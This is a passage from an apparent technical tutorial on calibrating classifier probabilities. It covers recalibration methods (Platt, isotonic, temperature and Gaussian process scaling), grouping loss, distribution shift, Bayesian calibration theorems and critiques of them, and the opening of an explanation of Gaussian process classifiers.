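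Platt scaling can make calibration worse if z is itself a probability. Silva Filho and colleagues show that an S-shaped function of the probability fits an underconfident classifier well, because it pushes predictions away from the middle, but fits an overconfident one badly and distorts a calibrated one. If a calibrated classifier's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting curve turns 0.75 into 0.79 and 0.99 into 0.93. Using the log-odds as z avoids this, because a = 1 and b = 0 then leave every probability unchanged. Beta calibration, q = σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c), adds a third parameter so that it can correct the two ends of the scale by different amounts. If a = b, it is the same as Platt scaling on the log-odds.

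### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Among all maps with this property, it picks a step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out cases. The usual algorithm sorts the cases from lowest to highest score and starts with each case's outcome, 0 or 1, as its probability. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two neighbours and gives them their average outcome. It keeps merging until the probabilities never fall as the score rises.

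Suppose six held-out cases, in order of increasing score, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third value is higher than the fourth, so isotonic regression averages them, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. A new patient whose score is as high as the fifth case's gets a probability of 1, based on only two people. If that patient is healthy, the log loss is infinite. The number of steps can grow with the number of cases, so with little data the map follows individual outcomes. Platt scaling has too few parameters to do this, but it also can't correct a distortion that its sigmoid doesn't fit.

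Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on a range of classifiers. An early conference abstract of the work, by Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005), reports 2,000 models on each of seven problems. Boosted trees and support vector machines had much to gain because their probabilities had the S-shaped distortion that Platt scaling can undo. After recalibration, they and random forests gave the best probabilities. Neural networks and bagged trees (averages of trees grown on random samples of the data) were well calibrated from the start. Recalibration can therefore allow a classifier that separates the classes well but gives poor probabilities to overtake one that was already well calibrated. Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling when held-out data were scarce.

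### Temperature scaling

For neural networks with many classes, Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In the earlier example with 100 classes, doubling the logits raised the confidence from 0.92 to 0.9999, and a temperature of 2 brings it back down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that with two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0.

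Temperature scaling fits its single parameter, T, by minimising log loss on the held-out cases. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any standard algorithm can find the minimum. They also show that, at the best temperature, the actual average log loss equals the average log loss expected if the scaled probabilities were correct. An overconfident network's actual loss is higher than this expected loss, and raising T closes the gap.

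The method fails if the network classifies every held-out case correctly. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the fitted map would make every prediction certain. A small sample can contain no errors by chance. A network that is right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of classifying 50 held-out scans without an error. Mattei and Loureiro mention one remedy, which is to forbid temperatures below 1 so that recalibration can never make the network more confident.

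### How well it works on ordinary test data

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on test data from the same source as the held-out data. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Isotonic regression, which they applied to each class separately, left an ECE of 5.0% on CIFAR-100 and 4.8% on ImageNet. Temperature scaling helped on every data set except a collection of Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already below 1%.

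More flexible maps often did worse than a single scaling factor. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Guo and colleagues fitted these parameters on 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images, and matrix scaling raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Mattei and Loureiro cite later work in which careful regularization made it competitive. When Guo and colleagues gave each class its own scaling factor, the fitted factors were nearly equal, so a single factor had made most of the needed correction. This fits the explanation that these networks are overconfident because training has inflated all their logits.

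Temperature scaling also takes very little compute, since finding T took a fraction of a second and the network doesn't need retraining. Accuracy stays the same, because dividing all logits by a positive number doesn't change which is largest. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear map of the logits has this property. Platt scaling with b ≠ 0 can change some predicted classes because it moves the point at which the probability crosses 0.5, and isotonic regression on many classes can change which class has the highest probability.

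The same corrected probabilities are also useful for many different decisions. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a false positive that is four times as bad as a false negative. The best rule is then to predict the positive class only if its probability is above 0.8. If that ratio changes, the threshold changes but the recalibration map stays the same.

### Cases with the same score

Suppose that a classifier gives a risk of 0.7 to two equally common groups of patients, and that the true rate of disease is 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in the other. Among all patients with a stated risk of 0.7, 70% have the disease, so calibration is perfect. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A classifier that gave each group its true rate would have a Brier score of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is the grouping loss, which arises from giving one probability to cases whose true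 probabilities differ. A doctor who treats everyone with a stated risk above 0.6 will treat both groups, although the true risk in the second is only 0.5.

None of the maps above can remove this loss, because patients with the same score always get the same probability. In general, let S be the stated probability, Q the true probability given everything in the input, and C the average of Q among cases with the same S. The expected Brier score is then

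E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first term is the calibration loss, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the randomness that remains even for someone who knows Q. If the classifier had stated 0.8 for both groups, the terms would be 0.01, 0.04 and 0.17. Recalibration would lower the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.21, but removing the grouping loss of 0.04 would require a better classifier.

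*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) proves that a recalibration map leaves the grouping loss unchanged if it never sends two different scores to the same probability. Isotonic regression can increase the grouping loss because its flat steps send different scores to the same probability.

Measuring the grouping loss is hard because nobody knows the true probabilities of real cases, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They sort test images into 15 bins by confidence. Within each bin, they use half of the data to fit a decision tree that divides the images into regions based on the signals in the network's second-to-last layer. On the other half, they compute how often the network is right in each region. If its confidence is 0.7 in two regions but it is right on 60% of the images in one and 80% in the other, the squared differences from 0.7 give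 part of the grouping loss. This method doesn't measure differences within regions, so the true loss is at least as large as the lower bound. The estimate also needs two corrections, one for regions that differ by chance and one for bins that combine slightly different scores.

They applied this to 15 networks trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. For ConvNeXt Tiny, isotonic regression reduced the calibration loss from 0.017 to 0.000, to three decimals. The lower bound on the grouping loss was 0.036 before recalibration and 0.039 after, about the same as the loss in the example with two groups of patients. The recalibrated network was strongly overconfident on some kinds of images and underconfident on others. A Vision Transformer with nearly the same accuracy had a bound of only 0.021 after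 recalibration, so the loss depends on both the network and the images.

These were favourable conditions for recalibration, since Perez-Lebel and colleagues fitted the map on renditions too. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, however, they found no substantial grouping loss in any network. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern. The lower bound on its grouping loss was 0.015 on topics it hadn't been trained on and 0.000 on familiar ones. A lower bound near zero doesn't prove that the loss is near zero, but these results suggest that on familiar data the score often contains most of the information in the network's features about its chance of being right.

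### Data from a different source

A recalibration map is fitted to one distribution of cases and may be wrong for another. For example, no single temperature suits inputs both near and far from the data in the two-class network from the previous section, whose logit rises to 20 far from the data. At a temperature of 2, that logit is still 10, and the probability is 0.99995. A temperature of about 49 would lower the probability to 0.6, but it would also give a case near the data with a logit of 2 a probability of 0.51.

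Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well recalibration works as data become less like the training set. They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, fitted the temperature on ordinary held-out images, and then tested on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also tested several other methods, including averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks. On the corrupted images, the median ECE was 0.127 without recalibration, 0.049 with temperature scaling and 0.037 with the ten-network average. On the worst quarter of the corruptions, the ECE was at least 0.288, 0.180 and 0.110 respectively. Temperature scaling still helped, but much of the overconfidence returned under severe corruption. On ImageNet it helped less, reducing the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.072, while averaging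 networks gave 0.032.

In one experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling worsened calibration under simulated drift, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. They trained a network on records of online advertisements to predict whether a user would click, then replaced some of the categories in the test records with random ones. A likely reason for the increase is that the network was slightly underconfident on ordinary records. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would sharpen the probabilities, while the drift was making the network overconfident. The newer image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident on ImageNet may carry the same risk, because their underconfidence offset the effect of corruption and recalibrating them on clean photographs would remove that offset.

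Temperature scaling did well in one test on entirely unfamiliar inputs. When Ovadia and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the network with temperature scaling spread its probability more evenly than the others. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence on every input, including those where low confidence is right, but it lowers confidence by the same amount on a house number and a cat with the same logits.

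If a hospital has labelled cases from the new source, it can fit a new map to them. A hospital in Innsbruck, for example, could recalibrate the coronary model on a few hundred of its own patients. Recalibration is harder when the hospital has new scans but no diagnoses for them yet. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, reports that existing methods for this situation often fail when the two sources differ a lot. Penso's alternative estimates the network's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the old ones and the differences between the two sets, then adjusts the confidence to match. The result can only be as good as that estimate, which the hospital can't check without labels from the new source.

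### Labels that hide disagreement

Recalibration also relies on the held-out labels, so it cannot account for disagreement between people that the labels leave out. Suppose that 70% of people see a cat in certain blurry photographs and 30% see a dog. If the data set records only the majority's answer, the label is always "cat". A network that assigns "cat" a probability of 1 is then perfectly calibrated on these photographs, and no map fitted to the labels would lower its confidence.

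Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured this effect on two datasets with many human answers per item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments per sentence pair on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Using half of the test cases, Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the distribution of human answers. On the other half, Dogah compared the resulting squared distances between the network's probabilities and the shares of people who gave each answer.

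The temperature fitted to single labels did worse than the one fitted to human answers in all nine combinations of model and data. The difference was only 0.002 to 0.003 for three ResNets on images, but 0.045 to 0.134 for three language models on two sets of sentence pairs. In the most extreme case, the distance was 0.302 with the temperature fitted to single labels and 0.169 with the one fitted to human answers, and the second temperature was 3.5 times as high as the first. Isotonic regression gave the same pattern, with differences of 0.002 to 0.003 for images and 0.054 to 0.136 for sentence pairs.

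The results for language probably overstate the effect of the labels. In five of the six language comparisons, the temperature fitted to human answers also had a lower ECE against the majority labels, in the most extreme case 0.041 compared with 0.241 for the ordinary temperature. The ordinary temperature was fitted to majority labels, so it should have done at least about as well on them if hidden disagreement were the only problem. ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous sentence pairs, and the models were right on only 50% to 53% of one of the two sets. Part of the difference therefore probably comes from testing on harder cases than those used to fit the ordinary temperature. The image results isolate the effect of the labels better, because both temperatures had nearly the same ECE on majority labels, and the effect was small in those results.

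Wrong labels have the opposite effect. Suppose a two-class network is right on 95% of cases, with a confidence of 0.95, but a fifth of the held-out labels are flipped at random. The network then agrees with only 77% of the labels, and a map fitted to them would lower its confidence to 0.77. Penso finds that recalibration is more sensitive to wrong labels than training is. This is a particular problem in medical imaging, where physicians disagree about diagnoses and developers sometimes use software to extract labels from written reports.

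### A Gaussian process as the recalibration map

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, replace the fixed formula of Platt or temperature scaling with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. They draw one hidden function g from it and apply this function to the score of every class. If z₁, ..., z_K are the scores, the corrected probability of class k is

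exp(g(zₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(g(zⱼ)).

The method starts with a distribution over functions g, whose average leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. Fitting to held-out data then changes g where the classifier's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. To make a prediction, the method averages over the functions that remain plausible. The resulting map is as flexible as the data warrant, without the jumps of isotonic regression.

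Wenger and colleagues tested Gaussian process recalibration with 1,000 held-out images. For a large network called NASNet on ImageNet, the ECE was 0.053 without recalibration, 0.052 with temperature scaling and 0.026 with the Gaussian process. InceptionV4 started with a low ECE of 0.032, which temperature scaling raised to 0.046 and the Gaussian process lowered to 0.027. The Gaussian process beat every other method on nine of the thirteen ImageNet networks and was close to temperature scaling on the other four. Isotonic regression raised the ECE of every ImageNet network to more than 0.25, probably because there were 1,000 classes and only one held-out image per class on average. With two classes, the Gaussian process did no better than isotonic regression, and Wenger and colleagues recommend a simpler method for that case. Recalibrating with the Gaussian process had little effect on accuracy,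 but the method doesn't guarantee this, because g can fall as well as rise.

Wenger and colleagues' method is still recalibration and not a Gaussian process classifier, because g takes the classifier's score as its input, while the hidden function in a Gaussian process classifier takes the original input itself. The averaging in their method accounts for uncertainty about scores that were rare among the held-out cases. A meaningless pattern that gets the same scores as a clear photograph of a dog therefore gets the same confidence.

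## Why should averaging over hypotheses give more honest probabilities?

Suppose someone tosses an unfamiliar coin once and it lands heads. Maximum likelihood gives heads a probability of 1 on the next toss, while averaging over all possible coins gives 2/3.

Write θ for the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. Here it is uniform, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. She then multiplies the prior density of each value by its likelihood, the probability that this value gave to the data, and rescales the result so that the total is 1. After one head, the likelihood of θ is θ itself, and the rescaled distribution, called the posterior, has density 2θ. The predictive probability of heads is the average of θ under the posterior:

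∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3.

The value θ = 1 has the highest posterior density, but 81% of the posterior probability is on values below 0.9, so the best-fitting hypothesis represents the plausible ones poorly.

In general, if D is the data and h a hypothesis, the predictive probability of class 1 is

P(y=1 | D) = Σₕ P(y=1 | h) P(h | D),

with an integral instead of the sum if the hypotheses form a continuum. In a Gaussian process classifier, each hypothesis is a whole function from inputs to probabilities.

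### Why the best fit is usually too extreme

Imagine a large collection of coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among the coins that land heads s times in N tosses, the frequency of heads on the next toss is (s + 1)/(N + 2). Maximum likelihood predicts s/N, which differs from this by

(2s − N)/(N(N + 2)).

The difference is positive when heads outnumber tails and negative when tails outnumber heads, so maximum likelihood is overconfident unless the two are equal. For coins with 9 heads in 10 tosses, it predicts 0.9, but the next toss lands heads only 83% of the time. Most of these coins have a bias below 0.9 and landed heads more often than their bias would predict, because many more coins overall have a bias below 0.9 than above it. For coins with 90 heads in 100 tosses, the next toss lands heads 89.2% of the time, so the prediction of 0.9 is nearly right.

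A single hypothesis can give an overconfident probability even if it lies in the middle of the plausible ones. Suppose a patient's log-odds of having a disease are equally likely to be 1 or 5. The middle value, 3, gives a probability of 0.95. But log-odds of 1 and 5 correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99, which average only 0.86 because the logistic function flattens as it approaches 1.

Averaging also accounts for how much the hypotheses disagree about a particular case. Suppose that every ill patient in the training data had both a fever and a cough, and every healthy patient had neither. "Fever means illness" and "cough means illness" then fit equally well. A classifier that uses only the fever rule will give a new patient with a fever but no cough a probability of illness near 1. Averaging the two rules gives this patient a probability of about 0.5, and still gives a patient with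 both symptoms a probability near 1. Recalibration could not separate these two patients, because the fever rule gives them the same score.

### A proof of calibration

Predictive probabilities are calibrated if four premises hold:

1. The prior is right. The true hypothesis h is a random draw from the prior.
2. The likelihood is right. Given h, the training data D arise with the probabilities that the model assigns to them.
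3. The computation is exact. The stated probability q is exactly P(y=1 | D, x), where x is the new input.
4. New cases come from the same process. The label y for input x is 1 with the probability that h gives it.

The proof takes three lines:

P(y=1 | q=p) = E[y | q=p]

= E[ E[y | D, x] | q=p ]

= E[q | q=p] = p.

The first line holds because y is either 0 or 1, so its average is the frequency of 1s. The second uses the law of iterated expectation, which lets us average y within groups first and then average the results. Each group contains the cases with the same training data and the same input. Cases in the same group have the same q, so the cases with q = p consist of complete groups. The third line uses all four premises, which together imply that the average of y within each group is q.

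To check this, suppose someone tosses 6,000 coins with evenly spread biases twice each. About 3,000 land heads the first time, and about 2,000 of those land heads again, which is a frequency of 2/3, as stated.

The proof holds for any new input x, even one unlike the training inputs, provided that the way x was chosen gives no further information about h. So the argument covers out-of-distribution inputs, for which a recalibration map has no such justification. For these inputs, however, the argument relies mostly on the first premise. Far from the training data, the average depends almost entirely on the prior, and the data cannot be used to check whether the prior is right.

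### Coins that do not match the prior

Suppose that a mint makes only coins that land heads 90% of the time, and that the Bayesian, who doesn't know this, uses the uniform prior. After one head she gives heads a probability of 2/3, so she is underconfident. If the first toss lands tails, as it does for one coin in ten, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and is right only 10% of the time. If the mint made only fair coins, she would be overconfident after either result, because she would still say 2/3 and be right half the time. These errors cancel over a collection of coins with evenly spread biases, so the uniform prior gives calibrated forecasts for the collection as a whole but not for each kind of coin.

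With the 0.9 coins, maximum likelihood has a lower expected calibration error than the uniform prior, 0.18 against 0.27, because after a head its forecast of 1 is closer to 0.9 than the uniform prior's forecast of 2/3. But maximum likelihood has an infinite log loss, because some events to which it assigns zero probability happen. More data reduces the Bayesian's error. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, her forecast with the uniform prior is 0.892, and only a prior concentrated very strongly away from 0.9 would have kept it far from 0.9.

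Even with the right prior, one set of forecasts may not look calibrated. Suppose the Bayesian draws a coin from the evenly spread collection, sees one head, and then forecasts the next 1,000 tosses without watching them. She has to give heads a probability of 2/3 every time, but the frequency of heads will be close to the coin's bias, which has only a 13% chance of being within 0.05 of 2/3. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a coherent Bayesian always expects to be calibrated if she learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but without this feedback she expects it only under a further condition. Developers usually train a classifier once and test it without feedback. The errors for different inputs may partly cancel, but the proof establishes calibration over many repetitions of the whole process, including the draw of the truth.

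### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved a theorem about a single long sequence of forecasts with feedback. His forecaster has one probability distribution, Π, over everything that could happen. Each day he uses Π and everything he has observed so far to state the probability of rain tomorrow. He is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can offer him a set of bets that he considers fair but that is certain to lose him money overall.

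A critic now picks test days by any rule that uses only information available before each day's weather is observed. She might choose all days with a forecast close to 30%, or all days that follow a rainy one. By the theorem, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the difference between the share of selected days that are rainy and the average forecast on those days tends to 0, with probability 1 according to Π.

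The proof treats the forecast errors as winnings in a fair game. Given everything known the day before, the expected difference between the outcome and the forecast is 0, and its variance is at most 1/4. Dawid gives the error on the jth selected day a weight of 1/j. The variance of the weighted sum can then never exceed

(1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) = π²/24.

The winnings in a fair game with bounded variance converge to a finite limit. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors tends to 0.

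The theorem's guarantee holds only "according to Π". In a comment printed with the article, Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered day. This person is coherent and expects perfect calibration, but the first dry odd-numbered day will prove him wrong.

Dawid found his own theorem troubling. Suppose that a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and that 80% of days turn out warmer than their medians. Raising tomorrow's median seems sensible, but he already computed it from everything he knows, including his past errors, so he must give a probability of exactly 1/2 to tomorrow being warmer than the median. Under his own distribution, whether each day is warmer than its median is like an independent toss of a fair coin, so no run of errors could persuade him that he is miscalibrated. If he recalibrates,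 he assigns two probabilities to one event on the same information, which is incoherent.

Dawid thought the forecaster should recalibrate anyway, and should hold his own distribution as tentatively as the output of a statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program, which users modify or discard once it clearly conflicts with reality. So someone who recalibrates a Bayesian classifier is rejecting one of its model's premises, which is reasonable if the outcomes have already given her grounds to.

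### Sequences that defeat a forecaster

Dawid wondered whether any coherent distribution could be calibrated whatever happened, though he doubted it. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. For any forecaster, Oakes constructs a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. If the forecaster says 30%, the chance might be 80%, so in the long run it rains on 80% of the days with that forecast.

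There is also a version without chance, in which it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace this argument back at least to Hilary Putnam in 1963. The uniform-prior forecaster then gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and it snows every other day, starting with the second. A critic who groups all forecasts near 0.5 finds that it snowed on half of those days and sees no fault. Separating the forecasts of exactly 1/2 from those just below it shows that it never snows when the forecast is 1/2 and always snows when it is lower.

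The forecaster fails because she treats the days as tosses of one coin, so she cannot represent an alternating pattern. Someone who considered that pattern would predict this sequence well but would fail on some other sequence.

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, kept calibration as a test of forecasts. He proved that any two sequences of forecasts that satisfy his criterion must agree in the limit. He proposed treating the agreed values as the objectively correct probabilities for that sequence of outcomes, relative to the information the forecasters used. This doesn't show how to find such forecasts, and a sequence of outcomes may have none. Mark Schervish had pointed out that every computable forecasting method fails on uncountably many sequences. According to Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Dawid replied that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives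 this set of sequences a probability of 0, so they are in one sense rare.

A forecaster can also avoid Oakes's result by randomizing. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* treats forecasting as a game against Nature, and a forecaster who may not randomize loses it. Vovk and Shafer let the forecaster draw each forecast at random and hide it until the outcome is known. They prove that he can then pass any given set of statistical tests, however the outcomes arise. He can do this without knowing anything about what he is forecasting, which is another reason not to treat calibration as evidence of understanding.

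The fourth premise of the calibration proof, that outcomes don't depend on the forecasts, holds for most classifiers. It fails when spammers rewrite their emails until the filter gives them a low probability of being junk, or when patients with a high predicted risk receive treatment that keeps them healthy. No choice of prior would make up for this without a model of how people respond to the predictions.

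### Is the certainty immodest?

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), Belot (2013) argues that the Bayesian's confidence counts against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. In his main example, a forecaster sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. Any finite beginning fits both answers. Belot calls the forecaster open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some further digits would bring her probability for "periodic" to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2.

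An opponent can keep such a forecaster undecided forever by repeatedly showing digits that raise her probability to 1/2 or more, then digits that lower it again. Belot shows that failure is typical in a topological sense, which can be defined by a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence. A set of sequences is negligible if the second player can keep the finished sequence out of it, whatever the first player does. Here the second player can use every turn to push the forecaster's probability up and then down again, so the set of sequences on which the forecaster succeeds is negligible, even though her prior gives success a probability of 1.

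Belot proves the same for calibration. On each turn, the second player makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, until the average error is at least 0.25 on either the days with low forecasts or the days with high ones. Every forecasting method, Bayesian or not, therefore fails on typical sequences. But only the Bayesian must be certain that she will succeed, and Belot complains that this makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

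How much this matters depends on whether topological typicality should guide anyone's expectations. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that the sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 are topologically negligible, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. The second player can stop the frequency from settling by adding ever longer runs of heads and tails. Someone who expected typical sequences would therefore expect a fair coin's frequency of heads never to settle, which seems a much stranger belief than the Bayesian's. However, Nielsen and Stewart (2019) argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that a rejoinder by Cisewski and colleagues attacks conditions that Belot doesn't endorse, and that a more compelling version of his argument is available.

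In his 2016 reply, Adam Elga instead suggests that Bayesians give up countable additivity, an axiom that the convergence theorems assume. Under this axiom, the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events e₁, e₂, e₃, ... happens is the sum of their probabilities. Elga would replace it with finite additivity, which requires this only for finitely many events. The weaker axiom permits a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each number has a probability of 0 and yet some number is certain to win. With this change, coherence no longer forces Bayesians to be certain of convergence. Dawid considered the same change for his own theorem in 1982, but believed that his general conclusion would still hold.

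For forecasts over a finite period, Dawid seems to be right. The variance of the average error over n forecasts is at most 1/(4n), and the proof needs only finite additivity. By Chebyshev's inequality, a coherent forecaster must therefore give a probability of at most 1% to an average error above 0.05 in 10,000 forecasts. Elga's proposal allows doubt about the infinite future, but someone who worries that her model is wrong wants to doubt the next 10,000 forecasts.

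Zaffora Blando also shows that Belot's objection doesn't apply to every problem. For several natural classes of questions, roughly those whose answers depend almost continuously on the data, convergence to the truth is topologically typical as well as certain according to the forecaster's own probabilities. But every sufficiently complex class contains some questions for which convergence is not topologically typical. Belot sees no special problem for a pragmatic statistician who uses Bayesian methods without claiming that rationality requires them.

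### Models that leave out the truth

Forecasts can become calibrated even if the prior isn't exactly right. If the model includes the true process and has a finite number of parameters, and the prior covers all their possible values, then under weak conditions the posterior concentrates on the truth. In Dawid's setting, the forecasts are then almost certain to be calibrated in the long run.

When there are infinitely many parameters, a prior can cover all the hypotheses and still lead its user, as data accumulate, to become ever more certain of a false one. Belot describes results by David Freedman that show this for estimating the chances of infinitely many possible outcomes. Priors over functions are also infinite-dimensional, and statisticians need further conditions to prove that they lead to the truth.

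The guarantee also fails under misspecification, when the model's assumptions are false. Suppose a Bayesian believes a coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, but the coin is in fact fair. Before the first toss, her forecast for heads is 0.5, which is correct. If heads are ahead of tails by d, her odds in favour of 0.7 are (7/3)ᵈ to 1. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, one side is ahead by ten or more over a third of the time. With a lead of ten heads, the odds are nearly 4,800 to 1 and her forecast is practically 0.7. She averages correctly over her two hypotheses, but the averaging no longer makes her cautious because one of them has almost all the weight. More tosses tend to make her more certain, although the favoured hypothesis may change.

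Misspecification can also make a Bayesian count the same evidence several times, as naive Bayes does. If a clerk records a single head three times and the Bayesian treats the records as three separate tosses, a uniform prior gives the next toss a probability of heads of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 instead of 2/3. One repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. In this example, where θ is the coin's probability of heads, η = 1/3 turns the likelihood θ³ back into θ and restores the forecast of 2/3.

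In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen show that a seemingly mild modelling error can cause problems that persist as data accumulate. They fit linear regressions, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs, under the standard assumption that the noise is equally large for every case. In their data it was larger for some cases than for others. As the sample grew, the posterior moved its weight to ever more complicated models instead of settling on a good simple one. Their method, SafeBayes, learns η from the data and tends to choose a small value when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. They call its results on their data "quite encouraging".

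This result is for regression and doesn't carry over directly to classification. The probability of a two-valued label also determines its noise, so a classifier can't assume the wrong amount of noise separately from the wrong probability. But its model can still exclude the true probabilities. For example, a logistic regression with age as its only input can't represent a disease that is common in children and old people but rare in between. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the best available weights, and averaging over the weights then gives almost the same predictions as maximum likelihood. A model can also treat cases as independent when they aren't, for example when a data set contains several scans of each patient. Averaging over a much richer set of functions reduces the problem of excluded probabilities but doesn't correct a false assumption of independence.

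### Caution where data are few

The uniform prior is one member of a family of priors, the beta distributions, with two parameters α and γ. After s heads in N tosses, they give heads a predictive probability of

(s + α)/(N + α + γ).

The parameters act like α heads and γ tails that the forecaster has already seen. The uniform prior has α = γ = 1. As α and γ both go to 0, the formula approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate s/N. Larger equal values of α and γ keep the forecasts closer to 0.5. With α = γ = 5, for example, a single head raises the probability of heads from 0.5 only to 0.545.

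Grefsrud and colleagues point out that two properties one might want from this formula conflict. One is unbiasedness, which means that the estimate, averaged over all possible data sets, equals the true frequency ν. The average estimate is (Nν + α)/(N + α + γ), which equals ν for every ν only if α = γ = 0. The other is a forecast of 0.5 when there are no data, which requires α and γ to be equal and above 0, because with no tosses and α = γ = 0 the formula gives 0/0.

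The conflict arises with any formula. Let a be the forecast after one head and b the forecast after one tail. The average forecast is aν + b(1 − ν), which equals ν for every ν only if a = 1 and b = 0. So an unbiased forecaster must be certain of heads after one head and certain of tails after one tail. Unbiasedness is therefore different from calibration. For coins with a bias of 0.9, these forecasts average 0.9, as unbiasedness requires, but each forecast is either 1 or 0, and both are wrong.

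A forecast of 0.5 is sensible only for someone with no reason to expect one class more than the other. If a disease affects 2% of patients, setting α = 0.04 and γ = 1.96 gives a predicted risk of 0.02 before any data and 0.35 after one ill patient.

The influence of any prior shrinks as data accumulate, so the conflict matters mainly where data are scarce. In classification, data can be scarce for some inputs even when the data set is huge. Suppose that 2,700 of the 3,000 training patients who closely resemble a new patient had the disease. The uniform prior then gives a risk of 0.8997, almost exactly the observed frequency of 0.9. If only one training patient resembles the new one, and that patient was ill, the risk is 2/3, and if none does, it is 0.5. To calculate these risks, we have to decide which patients are similar enough to count. A Gaussian process classifier instead uses a kernel,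 which makes similarity a matter of degree.

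## How does a Gaussian process classifier arrive at a probability?

A Gaussian process classifier assumes that an unknown function determines how likely each patient is to be ill. To make a prediction, it averages the probabilities given by the functions that are plausible given the training data. Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006) is the standard textbook on the method.

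### A prior over functions

The function f takes a patient's measurements x and returns a number. A large positive number means the patient is probably ill, a large negative number means the patient is probably healthy, and 0 means both are equally likely. Nobody observes f directly, so researchers call it a hidden or latent function.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A function can have values at infinitely many inputs, so the definition uses finitely many at a time. A random function f is a Gaussian process if its values f(x₁), ..., f(xₙ) have a joint normal distribution for every finite list of inputs. The mean function m(x) gives the average of f(x), and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). Together they determine the distribution. Most Gaussian process classifiers set the mean to 0 everywhere, so the kernel contains all their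 assumptions about f.

A common choice is the radial basis function kernel,

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

The output variance v is the variance of f at any single input. If v = 4, the standard deviation is 2, so before we see any data, f(x) is between −4 and 4 about 95% of the time. The length-scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation between two values of f falls as their inputs move apart. Suppose x is a single blood measurement and ℓ is 10 units. The values of f for two patients have a correlation of 0.61 if their measurements differ by 10 units, 0.14 if they differ by 20 and 0.01 if they differ by 30. If we learned that f is 2 for one patient, our best estimate of f would rise from 0 to 1.21 for a patient 10 units away, but only to 0.02 for a patient 30 units away.

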